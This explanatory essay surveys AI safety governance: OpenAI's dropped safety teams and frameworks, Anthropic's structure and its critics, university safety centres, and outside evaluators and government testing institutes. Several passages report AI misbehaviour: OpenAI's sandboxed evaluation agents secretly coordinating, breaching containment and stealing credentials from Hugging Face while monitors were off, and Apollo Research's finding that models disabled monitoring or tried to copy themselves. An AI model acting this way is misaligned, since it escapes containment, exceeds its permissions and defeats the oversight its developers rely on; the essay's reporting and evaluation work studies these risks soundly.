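The foundation hired its first full-time staff in March 2026 and still had no chief executive in September. It funds work on curing diseases, the economic effects of AI, community support and "AI resilience", a programme that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads. It planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year, about 0.5 per cent of its stake. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt from the US rule that private foundations pay out roughly 5 per cent, which would be $10 billion in its case. Most of its wealth is in shares of an unlisted company, and a new organisation can't spend $10 billion sensibly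 in its first year. But if Altman is right about how soon AGI will arrive, the foundation has less time than most charities.

### What happened to particular promises

OpenAI's first well-known safety measure was the staged release of GPT-2, a language model announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce spam and fake news, so it published a small version and held back the full one. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, after it found no strong evidence of misuse. Critics called the delay a publicity stunt. Whatever the motive, OpenAI did what it had announced, and the nine-month delay did it little commercial harm because GPT-2 was not a product.

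The Superalignment team was a larger commitment. In July 2023 OpenAI said the team would work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, and would receive 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The pledge did not cover computing power secured later, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 per cent of the new total. OpenAI also set no yearly schedule, so nobody outside the company could tell when it had fallen behind.

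Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after making the commitment. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams, so some of the work continued.

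Later teams did not last much longer. OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness group in October 2024. In The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders?*, Alnoor Ebrahim cites a Platformer report that it has also disbanded its Mission Alignment team. Ebrahim gives more weight to OpenAI's mission statement, which no longer mentions safety or being "unconstrained" by the need to make money for investors. He thinks this change puts profit above safety. However, the new wording is essentially that of the 2018 Charter. Losing the teams seems a more serious sign, because it affects who does the work.

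OpenAI also reversed its position on military work. The Future of Life Institute lists it with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that once banned military uses of their models but gradually changed their policies between 2024 and 2026.

OpenAI's main written safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets out when a model is safe to release. It requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability, and it covers models used only inside the company. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. This framework doesn't require OpenAI to stop developing such models, and it applies mostly to models released outside the company. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer framework, so the weaker commitments are the enforceable ones.

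That summer, OpenAI was evaluating unreleased models in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a program away from the internet. About 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and stole internal credentials and private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

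OpenAI had received several warnings. On 27 June, its staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but said there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests three days later. Its monitors, which scanned a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these evaluations.

These mistakes could have come from haste or overconfidence, so they don't prove that directors put profit first. But the safety committee's powers are of little use if nobody tells it about the warnings, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone did. Afterwards OpenAI slowed its training and promised to update the Preparedness Framework. It also paused some work on Astra, a then unreleased model, as Astra approached a critical level of hacking ability. The framework had no safeguards ready for that level, although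 it was meant to have them before any model got there.

### Anthropic's version

Several people who had run OpenAI's safety and policy work left to start Anthropic in 2021, along with Tom Brown, the lead engineer on GPT-3. They set it up as a public benefit corporation from the beginning. In 2023 Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. Because Anthropic was never a charity, it had less to give up than OpenAI did, and no attorney general could demand 20 concessions from it.

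A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Governance Intelligence describes a paper on mission directors at the two companies. The paper explains that this power protects investors from directors who answer to nobody, but may also weaken the directors when they try to put safety first.

Investors have the opposite complaint. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, Fried (2026) warns them that "mission" directors control both companies and may sacrifice profits without helping humanity. He considers the risk greater at OpenAI. As a precedent, he cites the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could defend its social mission whatever the cost to its owner, Unilever. He calls that experiment a spectacular failure.

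In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), a guest report for the AI Now Institute, Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, reaches almost the reverse conclusion. Lévesque compares the conduct of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three claim to serve humanity, but DeepMind belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation, so OpenAI and Anthropic should behave noticeably better if their special structures work. Lévesque finds that all three resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest. The cost of computing helps to explain why. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 but still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion, so it depends on investors who expect a return.

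Three companies are a small sample, and they differ in much more than their legal form. "Any tensions" is also too strong, because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and OpenAI's safety committee has delayed releases. But the main finding fits the events of 2023, when OpenAI's board had every legal power it needed and still lost.

In *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the report, Lévesque (2026) expects stock market listings to weaken the mission further while giving outsiders new ways to enforce it. Listed companies face stricter disclosure rules, and investors can sue over misleading statements. Delaware law also lets stockholders sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, but they normally need 2 per cent of the shares, which would be worth $10 billion in a company valued at $500 billion. Once the company is listed, shares worth $2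 million are enough. An advocacy group could conceivably assemble a stake of that size, though it would still have to persuade a court that the directors had failed to balance their duties.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a broad group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. Frank (2026) reported in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed it by the next evening.

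The signatories include the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Max Tegmark signed, although his Future of Life Institute had given Anthropic the best grade in its index. The heads of PauseAI and ControlAI also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, a competing AI company. The range of signatories shows wide distrust of Anthropic, but Verdon and PauseAI are unlikely to agree on what should happen to it.

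Critics mainly charge that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first. The Center for AI Safety adds that Anthropic presents this work to investors as a core advantage. Anthropic usually answers that others will build such systems anyway, so the dispute is over whether that justifies racing.

The statement also accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened" its safety pledges. Anthropic did weaken them in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Sarah Myers West of AI Now described that promise as central to the company's safety effort. "Quietly" is unfair, however, because Anthropic announced the change and newspapers covered it. West's colleague Heidy Khlaaf thought publicity was the purpose. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends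 core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she called it a way "to show that they're open for business".

Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to amend SB 1047, a strict safety bill, by removing most of its provisions for enforcement before any harm had occurred. After amendments, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The next year it endorsed SB 53, a milder bill that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, with fines for breaking their own commitments. Many companies would have preferred no law at all, but Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalise practices it already followed, so it gave up little by supporting the bill.

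The statement's final charge is that Anthropic uses safety as a brand to attract investors, staff and the public. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, reported that the company's share prospectus warned that its position on safety could provoke "political backlash". Because such a backlash could lose the company money, the warning is some evidence that the position is more than marketing. It is only modest evidence, since lawyers list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, and a reputation for safety can help with recruitment even if it annoys politicians.

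### Does a careful developer have to be at the frontier?

Anthropic argues for building the most advanced models because it believes powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful people take part. In its view, some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to them. A leading company can also show that safety measures are practical, hire people who would otherwise work for less careful firms, and get governments to listen. All this costs billions, which only a commercially successful developer can raise.

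Critics reply that another strong competitor speeds everyone up. As a hypothetical example, suppose a careless developer would build a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, and a careful one would build a system with a 10 per cent chance. If the careful company enters and has an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls to 15 per cent. But if the added competition leaves less time for safety research and raises each developer's risk by half, to 30 and 15 per cent, the overall risk is 22.5 per cent, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. With these figures, entering lowers the overall risk only if the faster race raises each developer's risk by less than a third.

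The history gives some support to critics who argue that careful entrants speed up the AI race. OpenAI was a careful entrant, founded partly out of concern about Google's lead. By 2021 some of its staff had decided that it was not careful enough and founded another competitor. PYMNTS credits Microsoft's later $10 billion investment in OpenAI with starting the race among the big technology companies. Google had most of the necessary research and might have reached the same point alone, but probably not as quickly.

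Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and a signatory of the statement, leaves open whether joining such a race can be moral. He argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that anyone who joins takes on a greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He complains that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, changed the subject in September when a television interviewer asked whether he believed AI could kill all humans. Anthropic has backed the option of a joint, verifiable slowdown, which goes some way towards what Soares wants. His standard is easier to apply than the probabilities above because the public can see what a company's leaders say and which laws they support.

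## What do university centres contribute?

A university centre has no product to release, so its staff can spend ten years on one problem and publish whatever they find. It can also award degrees, and its university's name helps persuade governments to listen to it. But it has to follow the university's rules on hiring, pay and grants, and it often depends on a few donors. AI Now left New York University to work independently. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) stayed at Oxford and closed in 2024 after years of conflict with its faculty.

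The first three centres in the table work mainly on safety and catastrophic risk, and the other four on ethics and policy.

| Centre | Founded | Early money | Main output | One result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | £1.3 million from James Martin, 2006–2012 | Books and papers on humanity's long-term future | The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began as one of its teams |
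| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | 2012 | Seed money from Jaan Tallinn | Research and workshops on extreme risks | A master's degree in global risk |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | 2016 | $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy | Technical safety research | Assistance games, a way to train AI assistants |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | 2016 | £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust | Research and teaching on AI and society | Animal-AI, a set of tests borrowed from animal psychology |
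| Institute for Human-Centered AI, Stanford | 2019 | Private gifts | Research and the yearly AI Index | A national computing scheme for researchers |
| Institute for Ethics in AI, Oxford | 2019 | Part of a £150 million gift from Stephen Schwarzman | Academic philosophy | Carissa Véliz's book *Privacy Is Power* (2020) |
| Institute for Ethics in AI, Munich | 2019 | $7.5 million from Facebook | Joint projects by engineers and ethicists | Route-planning software for driverless cars |

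### Ten years on one idea

Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), but had not planned to announce it without substantial new money. Open Philanthropy funded the centre because it thought a well-funded centre at a major university would establish safety as part of mainstream AI research and make it easier for researchers to build a career in safety (*UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI*, 2016). It gave only a 50 per cent chance that after two years CHAI would be spending $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

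CHAI's best-known idea is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) set out an early version, with support from CHAI and the Future of Life Institute. The usual way to train an AI assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more common. But people sometimes give high ratings to convincing wrong answers, so this method can reward deception.

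In an assistance game, a human and an assistant both receive the same reward at each step, *R*(*s*, *h*, *a*; *θ*), where *s* is the state of the world, *h* and *a* are the actions of the human and the assistant, and *θ* is the goal. Only the human knows *θ*, so the assistant has to work it out from what the human does. Since the reward depends on the real goal, the assistant gains nothing by merely seeming helpful.

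Suppose a person and an AI assistant are building a wall ten blocks long, and the assistant assigns equal probability to the person wanting it three or four blocks high. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. If the assistant builds the fourth row at once, it gains or loses ten points, for an average of zero. If it works elsewhere until it sees whether the person starts a fourth row, it can add the other nine blocks only when the person wants them. That earns nine points half the time, or 4.5 on average. The assistant therefore has a reason to watch before acting, even if its designers add no separate rule telling it to be careful.

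For years researchers could solve only tiny versions of the game, mostly with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a simplified form of the building game Minecraft, where the goal could be any of more than 10<sup>400</sup> houses. A standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses were mostly wrong. The researchers then adapted AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, to predict the person's next actions and the likely reward, and to plan using those predictions.

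A simulated human working alone completed 70.8 per cent of a house in 200 actions. Together, the human and the assistant completed 79.8 per cent, and the human needed 158 actions. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human partner.

This is a good result for an idea that had looked impractical. But every block in a Minecraft house can be checked against a plan, and there is no such plan for judging a chatbot's advice about a divorce. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to extend the method to language models, which would also require an accurate model of how people behave. In the nine years between the two papers, companies built their products on human feedback instead.

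### The value of a university's name

University researchers can publish results that embarrass the industry. CHAI researchers found a simple way to beat Go programs that play better than any human. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, calls it a silly strategy that no person would fall for. A company that sells such a program has less reason to look for this weakness, and even less to publicise it.

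A famous university also makes strange subjects more respectable. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Skype's co-founder Jaan Tallinn started the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) to use some of Cambridge's resources and reputation to help humanity survive. According to CSER's *About us*, workshops it helped to organise at the Vatican contributed to the Pope's encyclical on climate change. A new campaign group with the same message would probably not have been invited to do so.

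A centre's access to policymakers is easier to document than its influence on policy. In the year to May 2023, Russell met officials or legislators in Britain, the United States, Singapore and several other countries. According to his report, he played a key part in getting recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see online, onto the European Union's list of high-risk AI. That list was still a draft, and the final law of 2024 left out the recommender systems of large social media platforms.

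Even a university centre with a famous name can be slow to develop. CSER's first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, three years after its founding. It later needed outside money to hire a director. Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* records that the institute's support paid for a five-year post, which the historian Matthew Connelly took up in July 2023. By mid-2025 the director was S.M. Amadae, according to a CSER job advertisement.

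CHAI has relied heavily on Open Philanthropy. The foundation renewed its grant in January 2021 with $11,955,246 for five more years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2021). That period would normally have ended in early 2026. CHAI was still active that June, when it invited about 250 people to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026).

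### The ethics and policy centres

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence brings philosophers and social scientists together with computer scientists. For Animal-AI, its researchers turned experiments on animals into virtual tasks, some of which test whether a program understands that food still exists after it disappears behind a wall. The centre's founding grant was due to last ten years from 2016, but the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which houses it, still listed it as an active research centre in July 2026. The institute has united the Leverhulme Centre, CSER and a third Cambridge centre since November 2023 (CSER, *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge*, 2023).

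Of the four centres, Stanford's institute has had the clearest effect on public policy. In 2020 its directors, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy, campaigned for the US government to give academic researchers the computing power that only large companies could afford. Congress ordered a task force to plan such a scheme, Li served on it, and the National Science Foundation started a pilot in January 2024. Stanford and other universities stood to benefit, so the directors were partly lobbying for their own institution.

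Of the two institutes that share a name, Oxford's mainly employs philosophers and belongs to the same faculty that housed FHI, while Munich's pays for joint projects. One of these projects helped to produce *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023). The paper describes software that estimates how much risk each possible path would impose on everyone nearby and gives extra weight to whoever would be worst off. A car might then leave more room for a cyclist even if this slightly raises the risk to its own passengers. Facebook's funding made the Munich institute controversial from the start, but anyone can inspect this method.

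### Teaching, and what students retain

Training people may be the most dependable contribution a university makes. CHAI's students published 32 papers in the year covered by Russell's report. Four finished doctorates and went on to DeepMind, a Berkeley laboratory, a professorship at Carnegie Mellon and FAR.ai, a new safety research company. These moves spread CHAI's ideas, but a donor who funds independent research may end up paying to train staff for AI companies.

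Universities often can't match those companies' pay. In April 2026, CSER's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026) offered £31,236 to £46,049 for a post on a programme that connects civil servants with research.

CSER admitted the first students to its master's course in Global Risk and Resilience in October 2025. CSER says the course is meant to train future researchers and people who will apply the subject in government and business. It lasts a year, so it is too early to know what its graduates will do.

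The evidence on shorter ethics teaching is mixed. Horton and colleagues (2022) found in *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses* that short modules at the University of Toronto made students more interested in ethics and more confident about dealing with it. These findings come from students' own reports, which don't show whether their judgement improved.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of workplace dilemmas. Telling some of them to consider their profession's code of ethics had no observable effect on their answers. But reading a code is a very weak form of teaching, so a course with discussion might do better.

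One experiment outside computing suggests that ethics teaching can change behaviour. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer randomly assigned philosophy students to discuss either eating meat or giving to charity, then checked campus restaurant receipts. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had discussed eating it, and stayed at 52 per cent among the others. A similar test of AI ethics teaching would be much harder, because researchers would have to follow graduates into their jobs and find out what they refused to build.

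### How the Future of Humanity Institute grew

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began with a three-year grant and lasted 19 years. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, had given Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of that money paid for Nick Bostrom to hire a few researchers to think about humanity's future. They had no teaching duties. Sandberg (2024), who was one of the first researchers there, describes FHI's approach in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* as finding a neglected subject, showing that progress was possible and moving on once others had taken it up.

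*Superintelligence* was one product of this freedom. Bostrom started a book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI kept growing, and he published it as a separate book five years later. The institute also trained people who later shaped the industry. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, for example, Jan Leike helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback after a period at FHI. But Carla Cremer, a former FHI scholar, says in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of Ough's 2025 book, that a good part of the institute's research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to understanding global risk.

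In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, at the time the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. FHI never spent a large part of it, because the faculty had little capacity to process new appointments and later stopped them. At its peak the institute had about 40 staff, most of whom were not philosophers, and it had outgrown the faculty that housed it.

### Why it closed

FHI's staff complained most about delay. One small grant took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after both the donor and the university had approved it. The AI governance team, by then FHI's largest, left Oxford in 2021 to escape such restrictions. During the pandemic, Jan Kulveit wanted to expand a Covid forecasting project to warn of a second wave. A donor offered to fund the expansion, but it never happened because the university's rules made the money too difficult to accept. Part of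 the difficulty was that Kulveit wanted to hire outside software engineers.

The university also had complaints about FHI. Ough reports that FHI staff travelled without risk assessments, used Gmail instead of the official email system and forgot to cancel a visitor's SIM card, leaving the faculty with the monthly bill. These are minor matters, but they suggest that FHI didn't see following the rules as its responsibility. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university.

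Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2020. It allowed occasional exceptions, but by June 2022 the institute's staff had shrunk to its 2017 size.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 email in which he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. Oxford suspended him and investigated. In August it told him it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. During the suspension he could not contact his colleagues, and the university would not discuss the institute's future with them because that was a matter for him as director.

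Senior staff considered appointing a chief executive to run the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) while Bostrom led the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty or leaving the university. They were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and they suspected the philosophy faculty of blocking the move to physics. In late 2023 the philosophy faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, a researcher, learned of the closure in March 2024 from an IT worker who needed his computer back. FHI closed on 16 April.

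Oxford has never publicly explained the decision in any detail. It told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research". In another statement, quoted in the forum thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down*, it called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers. Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. Bostrom called the closure "death by bureaucracy", according to the Oxford Times article *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*.

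These accounts all describe a failed administrative relationship and differ mainly over whose fault it was. The dates partly support Oxford's denial about the email, since the freeze began more than two years before Bostrom's apology. FHI may still have lost allies because of the scandal when it needed a new home. Most of the detailed evidence comes from FHI's side, because Chris Timpson, who became the faculty's chair in 2018, declined to be interviewed.

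Even so, some of that evidence counts against FHI. Sandberg admits that FHI did not invest enough in university politics. The Global Priorities Institute, which studied similar questions in a more conventional academic style, was still open in the same faculty when FHI closed. The faculty apparently accepted research on these questions, at least when it took that more conventional form.

Within four months Oxford had announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the philosophy faculty, with new staff and a promise of "big-picture thinking". By 2025 several former FHI researchers, including the philosopher Toby Ord, had regrouped at Forethought, a nonprofit in the same city with no tie to the university. The governance team that left in 2021 is now the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which described 2025 as its most productive research year so far.

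## Which other kinds of organisation joined them?

Most AI ethics and safety organisations founded in 2016 and 2017 mainly did research, as the Centre for the Governance of AI continued to do after leaving Oxford. Many of the organisations that joined them did other work. Some tested commercial products or investigated how companies treat workers, while others examined AI models before release or organised protests. Britain and the United States also set up government institutes to test models.

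### Critics and community researchers

Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016, while a graduate researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group combines art with research. According to Oxy Arts' *Algorithmic Justice League*, it tries to raise public awareness, give campaigners evidence they can use and strengthen the voice of the communities most affected by AI.

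Buolamwini's best-known research tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. For *Gender Shades* (2018), she and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and ran them through commercial programs. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. According to Stanford HAI's *Joy Buolamwini*, her method showed large racial and gender bias in services from companies including Microsoft, IBM and Amazon.

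The choice of photographs was essential, because if only five people in a set of 100 are darker-skinned women, a program can misclassify a third of them and lose less than two percentage points of overall accuracy. Buolamwini and Gebru also needed no permission from the companies, because the services were already on sale. AI Now had called for audits in 2017 but admitted that nobody had standard methods for them. *Gender Shades* provided a method for at least one kind of product.

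Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021, a year after her disputed departure from Google. One of its main projects concerns data workers, who label and check training data. Tech Policy Press' *Data Workers in Their Own Voices* lists Venezuela, Bulgaria, India, Mexico, Kenya and the Philippines among the places where companies outsource this work.

DAIR and the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin launched the Data Workers' Inquiry in July 2024. Data workers join as "community researchers", and each leads an investigation of their own workplace. They have produced reports, animations, documentaries and zines. Some of these describe psychological, physical and sexual abuse, and others cover attempts to form unions.

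*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* traces the method to the Marxist tradition of workers' inquiry. The workers help decide what to study and how to interpret it. Krystal Kauffman, who wrote the paper with Salim Wagner and colleagues, is herself a data worker and organiser. The project's leader, Milagros Miceli, insisted on paying the participants as researchers and letting them name the companies they worked for. On the Data Workers' Inquiry website, she recalls that funders nodded politely until they realised this was not another "responsible AI" project. Gebru was the first to agree.

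Workers will probably tell a colleague things they would not tell a visiting academic, let alone an employer's survey. But individual investigations can't show how common the abuse is, and people who volunteer may have had worse experiences than their colleagues. Their testimony could still help outsiders check the Partnership on AI's claim about data work at Google DeepMind. The Partnership wrote advice for companies that buy data work, whereas DAIR paid data workers to report on those companies.

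### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety does technical research, but it is best known for a one-sentence statement, published on 30 May 2023, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The idea for the statement came from David Krueger, who was later a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's safety index.

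*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement on AI extinction. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The forum announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* notes that Meta's executives were missing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says that staff confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. This was sensible, since some of the early names on the pause letter two months before had been fake.

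In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The center wanted to create "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. A researcher who worried about extinction might have kept quiet for fear of looking foolish, but that became less likely once Hinton and the heads of three leading laboratories had signed the statement.

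None of those three executives had signed the pause letter, which would have required them to stop training their largest models. The new statement required nothing of them. It set no deadline, proposed no policy and gave no estimate of the risk, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could sign alongside someone who put it at 50 per cent. This explains much of its success. The statement is good evidence that prominent people in the field thought the danger deserved attention, but not of how large the danger is. By warning that their products could end humanity, the executives also suggested that those products were powerful.

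Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, argued that it was not too early to build institutions, because few people had thought about pandemics before Covid-19 either. He also wanted an effort equal to the one that reduced the risk of nuclear war. That comparison is harder to act on, because governments negotiated over nuclear weapons after two cities had been destroyed, and in 2023 no comparable event had happened to persuade people who doubted the danger from AI.

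### What an outside evaluator does

An outside evaluator tests what an AI model can do and how it behaves, without working for the company that built it. METR, a Californian nonprofit, mainly studies what models can accomplish on their own. If a developer wanted to know whether an unreleased model could break into a company's network, an evaluator might build, for example, 50 practice networks, hide a password in each and give the model the tools a human hacker would use. A simple program would then check whether the model had found each password.

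The version meant for customers finds 5 passwords, fails to find 10 and refuses to attempt the other 35. Its score of 10 per cent is a poor measure of its ability, because someone who stole the model could remove the training that makes it refuse. The evaluator therefore repeats the test on a version without refusals, which finds 30. A careless test can easily make a dangerous model look harmless, so the staff also check the records of failed attempts for problems such as a broken tool, and try better instructions.

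Only a model's developer can supply the version that does not refuse requests. The developer also decides whether outsiders can use the model before release, read its full written reasoning or learn how staff use it. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies it has tried out risk assessments with. These companies have also given METR access to models and tokens, the units of text that companies usually charge for when someone uses a model.

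METR's first Frontier Risk Report covered the danger that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR examined what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might try and whether they would have the opportunity. This is worth studying because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

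METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the published version. Without this right of approval, they might have shown METR much less. But readers can't tell whether a company held back something damaging, so the published report is better evidence that the problems it describes exist than that there are no others.

The forum post *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* states that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". This is a fair description, since METR has no power to stop a release. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", citing free access to models as one example. An evaluator may lose its access if it is too harsh, but if it is too lenient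 it will lose the reputation that makes its approval worth having.

Evaluators need less help from developers when a model is already available to the public. For *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research, a London organisation that specialises in deception by AI systems, tested six models, most of them already public. It gave each model a goal and then let it discover, in a simulated workplace, that its developers wanted something else. Five of the six schemed in at least one test, for example by disabling a monitoring system or trying to copy themselves to another server. The tests were artificial, and in several of them Apollo told the models to pursue their goal at all costs, so the results show that the models could scheme but not how often they would do so in ordinary use.

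The field had mostly produced arguments and advice before METR and Apollo began measuring what AI models can do. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers can lower a company's grade for poor testing, but they rely on others for these measurements.

### The British and American institutes

Britain established its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month of the first international AI safety summit, and the United States started an institute with the same name soon afterwards. Both could offer companies resources that a nonprofit could not, such as government expertise on weapons and cyberattacks, some of it secret. Both changed their names in 2025.

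The British institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's priorities as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

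Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, told the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected what the staff had always worked on. This is at least partly true, because the institute had concentrated on advanced models from the start. It still studies some wider effects on society, including how chatbots persuade people, but a case like COMPAS, the biased risk score used in American courts, now clearly falls outside its remit. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute objected on different grounds. It saw the defence partnership as a sign of growing interest in military uses of advanced AI, which it considers a security threat in itself because the models are vulnerable to attack.

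The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 but remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for "censorship and regulations". CAISI would test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It would also assess foreign AI systems and guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The last task is odd for a testing body, because its findings might well support such regulation.

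In May 2026 CAISI made testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By then the White House had removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

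In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, according to a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but still had not published it in September. The public can't learn from unpublished results and outside researchers can't check them, though there are good reasons to keep some hacking tests secret.

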